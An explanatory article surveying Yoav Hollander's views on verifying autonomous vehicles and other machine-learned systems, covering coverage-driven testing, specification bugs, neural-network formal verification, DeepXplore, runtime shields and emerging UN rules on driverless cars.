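# Yoav Hollander on verifying systems built with machine learning

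## Why machine-learned components are hard to specify and verify

Yoav Hollander is a software engineer who has spent his career on verification, which means finding faults in engineered systems before they do harm. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*, in 1992 he developed e, a language chip engineers use to write automated tests, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson. In 1995 he founded the company that became Verisity to sell Specman, which generates tests from e code. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) he describes himself as a co-originator of coverage-driven verification (CDV), which by his account became the standard method for chips. Hollander (2015) introduced the Foretellix blog as an inquiry into whether CDV could work for much larger systems that include people as well as machines. Foretellix is now a company that sells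 verification tools to developers of self-driving vehicles, and Hollander is its founder and chief technology officer. His business therefore benefits from the argument that learned systems need more verification, which is a reason to seek outside evidence for his quantitative claims.

### How coverage-driven verification works

Nobody can test even a small system exhaustively. In Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization*, a post from December 2016, Hollander takes an arithmetic unit with two 32-bit operands and a 2-bit operation code. These 66 bits allow about 7 × 10^19 input combinations, but the engineers can simulate only one million runs. If they drew the operands uniformly at random, the chance that a given operand would ever be zero is about 1 in 4,300, and zero is one of the first values an engineer would want to try. So the engineers define "buckets", which are groups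 of values that might behave differently (zero, the largest integer, small negative numbers), and direct a share of the runs to each.

The same procedure works for one car overtaking another, a driving scenario Hollander mentions in Foretellix's *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017). An engineer describes the manoeuvre with open parameters for the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, the curve of the road, the weather and any oncoming traffic. A generator picks random values within stated limits, so that every run is different but plausible, and feeds them to the system under test, here a simulation of the complete car. A monitor checks each run and might flag any moment when the time to collision fell below a limit, or any crossing of a solid line without good reason. It also logs which parameter values came up. This log gives the functional coverage, which measures how many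 of the situations the engineers named were reached in the tests.

After a weekend of runs, the engineers may find thousands of overtakes on dry, straight roads and none on a wet bend with a truck approaching. They adjust the generator to produce the missing combination, group the failures by likely cause, fix the car and start again.

A full coverage log doesn't guarantee that the system works. Hollander advises visiting each bucket many times with fresh random values, because one visit shows only that one instance worked. The coverage figure can also drop suddenly when a new bug reveals that the engineers left out a whole set of buckets. Engineers also track implementation coverage, which counts the parts of the system, such as lines of code, that the tests have exercised. Tools collect it automatically, but it doesn't detect missing code. Tests can run every line of a program even if someone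 forgot to write half the functions.

### What learning takes away

Engineers can check ordinary software from the inside as well as the outside. They read the code, test modules one at a time and trace a failure to the line that caused it. In *Verification challenges of autonomous systems* (Foretellix, 2015), Hollander explains that much of this is lost when a component learns its behaviour from data. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between its nodes. Engineers can print the weights but can't read them as rules, and attempts to convert them into rules gave approximate results and scaled badly. Hollander repeats a quip that such systems "don't have a spec, they just have a résumé", meaning that engineers know what the component has done well so far but have no statement of what it will do next.

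Engineers cannot predict by reasoning how the network will respond to a situation missing from its training, such as a stretch of road that a flood has washed away. They cannot verify it module by module, since it has no modules with separate jobs. They also cannot measure test coverage in as much detail. A chip engineer can check whether the tests tried a full buffer and a non-full buffer in each of a controller's five states, ten combinations in all. A network has no such named internal states, so the engineer can count scenarios but cannot break them down by what was happening inside the network.

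The usual way to fix a wrong answer from a machine-learned component is to add the situation, with the right answer, to the training data and train again. Without a lot of further testing, nobody can tell whether this removed the whole bug or only some of its manifestations. In Foretellix's *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?*, from September 2016, Hollander cites Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, who said that two hard parts of verifying learned systems are debugging them and fixing one behaviour without changing anything else.

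Rare events add to the difficulty because they seldom appear in training data, and learning algorithms do poorly with few examples. A Foretellix post of August 2016 gives near-accidents and a goat on the road as examples. The component is therefore least trained for many of the cases that matter most for safety. In December 2025 the company announced a product with the data firm Voxel51, and Foretellix's *Joint solution enables end-to-end data curation, audit, reconstruction, and scenario variation* (2025) still describes the scarcity of unusual events in real driving data as a central bottleneck. This claim helps sell the product, but it matches what Hollander wrote nine years earlier, before the company had the product.

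A component that keeps learning after delivery poses a separate problem, because the car on the road is no longer the one the engineers tested. Some regulators disliked such learning for that reason, and in 2016 Hollander expected makers of autonomous vehicles to mostly avoid it.

Hollander's example of a person painted on the side of a bus shows several of these problems at once. Suppose a car brakes hard in moving traffic because its vision network reported the painted figure as a pedestrian. The engineers have no source code to step through. They must reconstruct the camera and sensor streams as the network received them, and find out what the rest of the car relied on it to do. They must also ask, as Hollander does, whether anyone had considered painted figures or heavy fog, and whether the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, should have been used to check that the pedestrian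 was real. Each question leads to a different repair in a different part of the car. If the engineers only retrain the network on pictures of decorated buses, it may still mistake figures on vans and billboards for pedestrians.

How much this matters depends on how much of the system is learned. In 2015, most products used learning for narrow tasks inside ordinary software. Hollander's example was a chess program that used neural networks for three functions, such as scoring positions, and plain C++ for most of the rest.

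### Gil's objection

A reader who signed as Gil disputed the premise in the comments under the September 2016 post. Gil wrote that every point about learned systems applies to any system composed of many complex algorithms. In Gil's view, machine learning is complex linear algebra on large data sets, and verifying it is no different in kind from verifying other hardware and software.

Hollander replied that the difference is inherent, and pointed to comma.ai, a company whose driving system used learning for the entire job, from recognising objects to turning the wheel. He granted that testing such a car purely from the outside is the same task as testing any other car. But with a conventional car, testers can also test each module separately, measure coverage of module states, and reason about what a proposed fix will do. Hollander said that "none of that is applicable" to the comma.ai system.

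Gil answered that designers can build a learned system to be verifiable, for instance by replacing one network that sorts images into many classes with a chain of networks that each recognise a single class. Gil also suggested that when the system stays a black box, engineers can focus on the test environment. If they can show that they tried every type of car approaching from all 360 degrees in a stated range of lighting, they can be confident about those conditions.

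By this point Hollander and Gil mostly agree. Hollander concedes that outside testing is the same job for both kinds of system, and Gil, by advising that the network be split up, concedes that an undivided one is harder to verify. The remaining question is whether designers will accept the drawbacks of splitting it. Shortly before, in the August post, Hollander had imagined dividing a driving network into one part that describes the scene in human terms and another that acts on the description. The result would be easier to explain, but he thought it would probably be much less capable and that developers would seldom make that trade. Neither he nor Gil offered a measurement.

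In *Coverage-driven alignment* (2026), Hollander writes that developers increasingly train autonomous vehicles end to end, which leaves no clear interfaces between modules to verify against. He proposes using coverage dimensions such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers to impose a structure from outside, which is close to Gil's second suggestion. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues note that end-to-end designs may reduce the defects that arise when engineers join modules together, but bring non-determinism and behaviour that nobody can explain.

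Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) independently support Hollander on the importance of the inside view. Their paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, starts from the principles of classical assurance, which require a near-complete understanding of critical components, and holds that testing alone is insufficient. This position also challenges Hollander's remedy, because it implies that more testing from the outside cannot fully replace a lost inside view. Engineers would also need something like formal proof or runtime guards that can override the learned part.

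### Spec bugs

The failures described so far are of components that don't do what their makers wanted. Hollander considers it more dangerous when the makers never wrote down what they wanted. In *Spec bugs*, a set of slides from October 2025, he defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". His standard example is a delivery robot that stood still at the edge of a street crossing and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. In the slides he says that probably nobody had thought of a robot doing nothing as unsafe. By July 2026 he had dropped the "probably" and written that it had never occurred to anyone. The earlier wording is safer, since neither text cites the robot's requirements.

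Foretellix's *It’s the spec bugs that kill you* (2015) describes an older and deadlier case. An American soldier in Afghanistan used a GPS device to set the coordinates for an air strike, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the coordinates to the device's own location, and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades. The programmer had probably implemented and tested exactly what the low-level specification required. The mistake was that nobody had worked out what the general requirement that the device must not harm its operator meant for a battery change. Here too, Hollander says he is inferring the cause from the outside.

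Both bugs were easy to fix once known. Hollander argues that engineers cannot list such cases in advance, and that mature fields such as civil aviation are safe largely because they have had decades to collect them. Self-driving cars and robots lack that history, and they operate among people and other machines whose behavior nobody specified.

An implementation bug violates a stated requirement. Hollander's example is a medical system that fails to diagnose a rare disease missing from its training. With learned components, it can be hard to tell implementation bugs from spec bugs. The painted pedestrian is an implementation bug if the system was required to distinguish people from pictures of people, and a spec bug if nobody had mentioned pictures.

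Hollander claims from experience that spec bugs kill more people and projects than implementation bugs do. SRI International (2025), a research institute with a long record in formal methods, says in a slide presentation that errors occur at least as often in specifications as in implementations. SRI reached this view independently and favours a different remedy, but it offers a practitioners' judgement about frequency rather than a count, and it does not address deaths.

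The October 2025 slides add that end-to-end driving makes the problem worse. Developers first train the system to imitate good human drivers, then refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable behaviour. At the start, the specification is little more than "drive like a good human, but more safely". The developers then add scenarios and checks one at a time, and these gradually become the specification. In a conventional project, a team has to write down what the perception module will pass to the planning module, which may prompt somebody to ask what happens when the sensor is blocked or the object is unfamiliar. An end-to-end project has almost no such interfaces, so writing things down seems less urgent and the team loses this prompt to ask such questions. Testers then have to find the omissions from outside, in a system that may behave differently when they repeat a run.

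However, a system trained on recorded human driving may pick up some of the many manners that no requirements document would list. Hollander allows for part of this in Foretellix's *AI, Autonomy, V&V and Abstractions*, written around 2024, where he says a trained system has the advantage of not being confined to concepts that humans have defined, so it can also handle vague cases. End-to-end cars might therefore make fewer mistakes caused by forgotten rules, though the slides do not compare the two designs to test this. Hollander does argue that the remaining mistakes are harder for engineers to track down.

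### Machines that arrive without a specification

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on a large share of the text on the internet. Hollander saw it as a more extreme form of the same problem. Engineers normally decide what a machine should do and then build it. In Foretellix's *GPT-3 and verification*, he describes machine-learning research as a somewhat alien source of ever more capable machines that come with no clear statement of what they can and cannot do. People have to find that out afterwards, a stage he compares to observing wildlife. For example, early users noticed that GPT-3 gave bad answers to nonsense questions. Then one of them found that a suitable opening text made it reject such questions.

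The verification ratio is the fraction of total engineering effort that goes into verification. Hollander put it above 50% for chips (without giving a source), much lower for typical web software, and probably much higher for a lunar lander. He expected it to be significantly higher than 50% for future safety-critical systems built on models like GPT-3. He argued that learning reduces the design effort per unit of complexity, while the verification effort stays the same or rises. For example, a project that spends 50 units of effort on design and 50 on verification has a ratio of 50%. If design falls to 20 units and verification stays at 50, the ratio rises to 71%.

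The forecast fails if automation reduces the effort of verification as fast as it reduces the effort of design. Hollander expects AI assistants to take over a growing part of the verification engineer's work, including sorting failures and writing tests. His argument therefore depends on a large part of verification remaining hard to automate for longer than design does.

Around 2024 Hollander wrote that the ratio "keeps growing", and in the 2025 slides he wrote that it grows for AI-based autonomy because implementation has become much easier and verification harder. In July 2026 Foretellix published his broader statement that intelligence is getting cheap and verification is becoming "the scarce, expensive part". He gives no figure for the ratio in any of these texts, and his definition of it changed from verification's share of all engineering effort in 2020 to time spent on verification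 relative to implementation around 2024. He also came to describe training as similar to verification, because developers fix a fault, such as a car reacting badly when others cut in, by collecting varied examples of that situation and training on them. If that work counts as verification, the ratio goes up without anyone testing more.

Hollander cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu as outside support. By his account, they use economics to reach the same conclusion about scarcity, even for honest models. Their argument is about what becomes scarce as AI gets cheaper, and it does not show how developers of autonomous systems divide their hours. Testing the 2020 forecast directly would require data on those hours, with the preparation of training data counted separately from verification.

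## What formal proof, testing and runtime monitoring can show

Developers usually test a learned component by training it on one random part of their data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Pei, Cao and colleagues point out in *DeepXplore* (2017) that this test data may exercise only a small share of what the network has learned, so a high score is weak evidence about rare inputs.

### Formal proof

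A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test. Hollander nonetheless expects it to play a limited role. In Foretellix's *Formal verification of really-complex systems* (2017), he says this is mainly because autonomous systems are too complex and their parts too varied. He grants that proof can find important bugs that other techniques would be very unlikely to find. But he says that engineers find most bugs, including most of the serious ones, in other ways, and that academic papers give a misleading picture of this.

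A commenter asked whether engineers could keep formally verified "fortresses of safety" inside a lower-quality system. Hollander replied that this is still module-level verification, and that a system built entirely from verified modules can have terrible bugs. In a 2020 Foretellix post on GPT-3, he also doubted how well formal verification would suit safety-critical products based on such models, writing that it "may be less applicable here than many would hope".

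*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) surprised Hollander by proving properties of 45 neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, were candidates to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 hidden nodes, takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

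A hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. To prove a property, the Reluplex program searches for an input that would violate it. If the set of nodes that output zero were fixed, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could solve them quickly. But 300 nodes with two states each allow 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex therefore starts without fixing the states. It lets node values temporarily break the output rule, repairs them one node at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same node five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the nodes, the program could often resolve the rest without further splits.

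Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and slow, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues report this behaviour as acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The attempted proof therefore exposed a fault in the stated property.

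Hollander had assumed that nobody could verify even these networks. He still couldn't see how the technique would extend, in concept or in scale, to a module that turns pixels and laser points into a list of objects. In Foretellix's *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification*, he called such attempts promising but limited. He was also impressed by APEX, a tool that analyses the movement of the car. For a lane change, the engineer states how the car moves, how uncertain the positions and speeds are, and what counts as unsafe. The tool shows that the car completes the manoeuvre in every case, or returns a case where it fails. Hollander expected formal techniques to become more useful as a source of interesting test cases.

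The tools scale much better than they used to. Researchers compare them every year at VNN-COMP, a competition in which each tool must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen, on 3,618 problems. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

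But that classifier has been the size limit since 2022, and some of the problems set on it involve changing only one pixel. The competition also includes two small vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as GPT-3. Their proposers used fewer layers and attention heads because transformers are so hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

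Hollander's conceptual doubt has held up better. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is close and to the left" as limits on the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a property should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation, but that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore often prove robustness around known examples. For a given image x̂ and a network f, they show that every image x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε gives nearly the same output, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

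Such a proof could establish that the network reports a pedestrian for a photograph of Hollander's bus with a person painted on its side, and for every slightly altered copy. The proof would be valid even though the network is wrong, and the car would still brake for the painting.

A proof about the network is also not yet a proof about the car. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs violating supposedly proved properties for this reason. Engineers would also have to prove that the network's property implies the one they want for the whole system. The 2026 competition introduced a new property language that helps engineers who already know what they want to state, because it can relate several networks, or several runs of one network, which the old language could not.

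AI is meanwhile making formal proofs easier to produce. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the programming agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, the tool that took second place in 2026, in two months. AI systems now also write very long mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. This weakens Hollander's objection that proof is too complex, but it does much less to answer his objection that specifications are incomplete. A proof needs a stated theorem, and in a spec bug nobody has stated the property to prove. Hollander's example is Spectre, a security flaw that leaked data through the processor's cache and stayed hidden for about 20 years, even though engineers often verify security formally. Easier proof could still improve specifications indirectly. Engineers could try to prove hundreds of tentative properties and learn from the failures, as happened with ACAS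 Xu, but somebody would have to propose each property first.

### DeepXplore and the exchange with its authors

Pei and colleagues tried to restore some of the insight into a system's internals that testers lose when the system is built with machine learning. They defined neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In all the networks they tried, ten random inputs ran every line of code but activated at most 34% of the neurons, so ordinary code coverage is useless here.

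Their program, DeepXplore, needs several networks trained for the same job. It starts from an input on which they agree, say a picture of a red car, and needs no human label. It picks one network j at random, and one inactive neuron n, and changes the picture x to increase

Σ(k≠j) F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that the picture belongs to class c (a car), f_n(x) is the output of the neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. The program therefore looks for a picture that activates a new neuron and that network j stops classifying as a car while the other networks continue to. It uses calculus to find the direction in which to change each pixel. The calculation is nearly the same as in training, except that DeepXplore adjusts the input instead of the weights. Constraints keep the picture realistic, for example by allowing only changes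 of lighting or small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues ran this on 15 networks for tasks that included driving, image recognition and malware detection. They found thousands of wrong behaviours, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left but steered right into a guard rail when the same picture was slightly darker. The generated inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3%.

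Hollander admired the paper and wrote to its authors, and Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* includes their replies. His main objection is that neuron coverage is a form of implementation coverage, so it cannot reveal what the developers left out. For example, a driving network might have only four neurons, which respond to an oncoming car on the left, a kerb on the right, a car ahead and a red light. A short test drive through Paris could activate all four, giving 100% coverage, even though the network has never driven on the left-hand side of the road. It has no neuron for an oncoming car on the right, because its training didn't require one, and neuron coverage does not show that this neuron is missing.

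The authors replied that they completely agreed and were considering measures of paths through several neurons. Hollander thought that combinations such as "car and dog" would help somewhat but would still describe only the implementation. The paper's results support him, because the complete test set of PDF files already activated all the neurons in the malware detectors, yet DeepXplore still found malicious files that these detectors marked as harmless.

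Hollander had a similar worry about comparing networks. If no developer thought of a tsunami, all the networks may be wrong together, and the program will find no disagreement. The paper argues that separately trained networks will seldom all make the same mistake, but its authors conceded that the method can't detect mistakes the networks share. Networks can also disagree when none is wrong, since a car can sometimes reasonably turn either way, and a person then has to sort the cases. Hollander would rather have people write independent checks, such as "don't run into other cars", though he admits that this is much more work.

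DeepXplore can also make only small changes. It can darken a street but cannot move the traffic to the other side. The authors accepted this and explained that larger changes are hard to steer with gradients; they were exploring networks that generate realistic images. They also agreed that a real car would have some non-learned wrapper around the network, so testers need to try each error on the complete car to know whether it matters.

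### Functional coverage and the search for spec bugs

Hollander instead proposes counting situations in the world. His list for a driving network begins with left turns, unprotected left turns, left turns with a car approaching, and left turns on a rainy day. If the list also has an entry for the side of the road, the count for driving on the left is still zero after the Paris drive, which shows that it wasn't tested.

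An end-to-end car is driven by a single network, but its verification environment can still consist of separate parts. In his 2025 slides, Hollander includes scenarios, checkers, a model of the domain and a coverage map among these parts, and engineers can read, correct and reuse each one. If a company plans to expand to Japan, its engineers add left-hand driving to the existing runs and keep the overtaking scenario. If most failures occur at junctions, they give junctions more weight. Foretellix's *Misc stuff* (2017) adds that the same environment should work in simulation, with real hardware attached, on a test track and on the street. However, engineers cannot learn from the environment why the network failed.

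But an engineer who never thought of left-hand driving will not put it on the list. To catch such omissions, Hollander recommends "shallow" mixing of many risk dimensions, such as weather, road type, country, equipment faults and the behaviour of others. His example is a collision between a robotaxi operated by Cruise and a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light, circumstances that are each easy to imagine separately.

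He doesn't define "shallow", but covering only pairs of values, for example, takes far fewer runs than covering every full combination. Seven dimensions with ten values each give 10 million full combinations, which is too many to simulate, but only 2,100 pairs of values. Each run covers 21 of those pairs. A thousand random runs will probably cover every pair, and will cover about 63% of the 35,000 triples.

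Hollander's other methods start from known problems. He advises engineers to look for precursors of accidents, such as a short time to collision or another driver running a red light. They should also generalise from each bug, so if a car fails in a tsunami, they should try a mudslide too. He also suggests working through common hazard patterns, such as changes of mode. The GPS device that reset its coordinates after a battery change would fit that pattern. Finally, engineers should test at the edge of the car's intended operating conditions, for example when snow starts to fall on a car approved only for snow-free roads.

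All these methods produce unusual situations, but a checker must still detect the bad outcome. Random mixing might well put a wheelchair user in front of a stationary delivery robot, but if the only check is for collisions, the robot passes even if it blocks the user's way. Hollander doesn't say how many spec bugs engineers have found with these methods, so the support for them comes from his experience and from examples explained afterwards.

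### Runtime guards and shields

Testing ends before delivery, or at least before the next release, and some failures will get through. Runtime guards are meant to catch these failures while the system operates. Hollander's 2017 posts describe four ways to make a learned controller respect safety rules, and he thought the variety might mean that none was clearly best.

The simplest way to make a learning system follow safety rules is to put the rules into training, with a reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for an accident. Hollander thought this insufficient, partly because too many dangerous cases in training would distort a car's behaviour in normal ones, and partly because engineers want to read the code to convince themselves that it matches the safety specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a more basic reason.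 A system that learns by trial has to try actions whose consequences are unknown, and even after training, penalties don't guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe one.

The other three designs keep some of the decisions out of the learned part:

- A program of written rules makes the top-level decisions, with learned components beneath it. Engineers could perhaps verify this program formally, but they would still have to verify the rest.
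- A shield, computed from the safety rules, blocks or replaces unsafe actions.
- The learned part produces only "desires", such as moving into the left lane between car A and car B, and a planner without learning carries them out if it can do so safely. This proposal came from Amnon Shashua and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye.

Hollander liked the Mobileye design because the learned part can afford to propose bolder manoeuvres, though he doubted that it solved every safety problem.

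Shielding has since become a research field, and Könighofer and colleagues explain in their review how a shield guarantees safety. Engineers write a simplified model of the environment and mark the unsafe states, such as a drone hitting a building. An algorithm then works backwards, marking every state from which the environment could force the drone into a marked state whatever the drone does, until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone out of the marked states. Where absolute safety is impossible, a probabilistic shield permits an action if the drone can still keep its risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a limit ε.

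In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered a package in wind on a small grid, with a horizon of 20 steps. The drone learned faster and earned higher reward with shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% than with no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. The zero-risk shield sent it on a long detour around a building. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but according to the review, real applications may need far more.

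The review agrees with Hollander about penalties and also shows how much a guard depends on its specification. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, and a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield whose only rule was to avoid collisions would not have helped the woman in the wheelchair either. The review even suggests braking as one of the fallback actions for a system that has left the safe region.

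A guard also complicates testing. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (August 2026), Hollander advised testing the main system alone, the guard alone and the two together. He was writing about language models, but drew the comparison with guards in self-driving cars. The main system needs its own test, in a sandbox with the guard off, because the guard would otherwise hide its mistakes. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 runs and the guard misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If a new version of the main system errs ten times as often, the two together will fail on average once in 10,000 runs, so 5,000 test runs will more likely than not show no failure. With the guard off, the same number of runs would show about 50 errors, compared with about 5 for the old version.

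Hollander suggests testing the guard alone by feeding it recorded violations. The combined test is still necessary, because the estimate above assumes that the guard's misses are unrelated to the main system's errors. If the guard and the main system depend on the same camera, they may miss the same pedestrian.

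## Which parts of verification need written rules

Engineers can use machine learning in the verification environment as well as in the car. In a Foretellix post of July 2017, Hollander considered whether learned components might eventually generate the tests, recognise what happened in them and judge the results, or whether people would always have to write some of this down. He used "rules" to mean everything people write, including requirements, scenarios, coverage definitions and checks. He concluded that some rules would always remain, but admitted that he had no good answer to how engineers should connect them with the learned parts.

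### Why a learned checker is tempting

Suppose a simulated car overtakes a truck. The verification environment must first recognise this as an overtake, which is not obvious if the car pulls out, hesitates and drops back. It must then judge whether the car drove too riskily or too cautiously. Hollander accepted that both decisions are fuzzy and hard to write as rules. Engineers could instead ask people to label many overtakes as good or bad, then train a network on those labels to grade new overtakes.

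Nearly every driving rule also has exceptions. A car should stay off the sidewalk unless it has to go there to avoid hitting somebody, and it should keep to the speed limit unless all the traffic around it is much faster. In Foretellix (2016), a post about checks without sharp limits, Hollander treated exceptions as a smaller problem than correct behaviour that still ends in an accident. Exceptions make the checking code complex, but the check works once engineers have written them in.

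### Checks that depend on frequency

In Hollander's example, a car is heading for an accident, and turning left reduces the chance of one to 10%. Turning left is the right decision, but about 10 of 100 simulated runs will still end in an accident. A check that reported every accident as a bug would wrongly report about 10 bugs.

Engineers have to ask instead whether there were more accidents than chance would explain. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k accidents in 100 runs is

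P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 100. Fifteen or more accidents have a probability of about 7%, so 15 would be weak evidence of a fault. Twenty or more have a probability of about 0.2%, which suggests that something is wrong with the car, or with the 10% estimate.

Much depends on that estimate. If braking would have cut the risk to 2%, a car that turns left and crashes in exactly 10 of 100 runs is making a bad decision, even though the count is exactly as expected. Small faults also take many runs to detect. Engineers would need roughly 1,500 runs to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the true rate is 12% and not 10%, while accepting a false alarm one time in 20. And if they apply the 20-accident limit to 1,000 such situations, about two will exceed it by chance.

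Hollander's 2016 example is a car that drifts over a lane line. One drift every 100 miles may be acceptable, but engineers would want to know if the rate is ten times as high on hilly roads with the sun ahead. Suppose such roads make up 1% of 10,000 simulated miles. The car will drift about 10 times there and 99 times elsewhere, a total of 109 that is hard to distinguish from the expected 100. The danger can grow faster than the drift rate. If two cars in neighbouring lanes are both ten times as likely to drift towards each other, the chance that both drift at once is 100 times as high.

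Engineers can find this fault if they thought in advance to count drifts separately for each combination of hills and sun. If they didn't, random testing helps much less than it does with ordinary bugs. Hollander compares the car with a router, a device that forwards packets of data, which corrupts a packet only when two long ones arrive together and an internal buffer is full. A random test that creates this situation once will expose the router's bug, even if nobody was looking for it, whereas a single lane drift doesn't reveal the car's fault. Hollander called finding such unforeseen combinations of conditions an open research problem, and suggested that machine learning might find them in the logs.

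Hollander's October 2025 slides still describe much of checking as statistical. In one example, near-collisions per kilometre in typical San Francisco traffic are 30% worse in a given week. But near-collisions per kilometre is a written, numerical measure. Uncertain outcomes therefore mean that engineers need statistics, but not necessarily a learned checker.

### The total-cost checker

Hollander tested the all-learned position by imagining its most ambitious version, a "total-cost checker". People would write only one formula, a weighted sum of accidents, delays and other costs, with no separate rules about sidewalks or solid lines. Learning would supply the rest of the specification and the checker itself, which would check that the car always acted to keep the expected total as low as possible.

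Such a checker would have technical problems even before a regulator saw it. To detect that the car missed the action with the lowest expected cost, it must estimate the costs of the alternatives, which is close to solving the driving problem itself. Gil, the commenter who disputed Hollander's view of learned systems in 2016, had already asked how engineers would verify the test bench. Expected costs also depend on how often each situation occurs in real traffic, and coverage-driven tests deliberately include rare situations more often than that. Hollander wrote in 2016 that he knew of no automatic way to convert failure rates in such tests into real ones. If the tests contain ten times as many sharp turns as real traffic, dividing the failure rate by ten would not work, because the effects are mostly not proportional.

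The weights would also be a problem, because time savings could offset accidents. If the formula counts one accident as 10,000 minutes of delay, a car that saves a minute on each of 10,000 trips but causes one extra accident ends up with the same score. An engineer who wrote "don't collide" as a separate rule would still see the accident.

Hollander expected regulators to find the total-cost checker absurd, because they would want detailed reports showing that the manufacturer had tested all the required scenarios and parameter values and performed all the required checks. Regulators or lawyers would also want to examine how the manufacturer had looked for unexpected bugs. In Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation* (2018), he proposed that regulators run perhaps 100 tests on a track and 10,000 in simulation, and also audit the coverage from the billion or so runs that the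 manufacturer needs for its own verification. A short fixed list of tests would miss rare cases, and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it.

Much of this forecast has come true. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved rules for fully autonomous driving that include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the rules on 24 June, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. As quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the regulation calls for the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the manufacturer's claim of reasonable coverage. Foretellix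 has a commercial interest in a strict reading, but under the quoted wording assessors do examine coverage in its own right.

However, the rules do not apply everywhere. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one version is binding in countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, while the other is a template that the United States and China can adopt or ignore.

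The rules also support Hollander more on coverage than on checking. A manufacturer has to document which situations it tested, but the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes don't require a person to write the check for each run. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Inside Global Tech summarises the main standard as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That is hard to turn into a list of rules. A manufacturer might therefore be able to use a learned checker if it could show that the checker was reliable.

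Even if a law required written rules, that would not show that they find more faults. Around 2024, in Foretellix's post on AI and abstractions, Hollander gave a better reason for having them. He replaced the regulator with a wider group of "assessors", including juries, fleet operators, carmakers that buy a driving system, and the developer's own engineers. In his view, none of them will accept "The AI said it's OK". A juror who learns that the car counted a two-second gap as safe can argue that this is too short, but would have nothing to dispute if told only that a network graded the manoeuvre 0.83. This supports written rules as a way of holding manufacturers to account, whether or not the rules find more faults.

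Hollander also claimed that rules are easier to inspect, understand and debug. This is true of one rule, but less so of a thousand rules with exceptions that depend on the country and the weather. Written definitions have two other advantages, even when there are many rules. First, engineers can aim tests at a written boundary. If a rule requires three seconds between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it, they can generate runs at 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. With a learned checker, they would first have to search for the boundary. Second, written definitions let different organisations count the same thing. In 2018 Hollander argued that everybody should decide in the same way whether a scenario took place and with what parameters, even if their simulators produce it differently. If two companies each trained their own network to recognise overtakes, nobody could compare their coverage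 figures.

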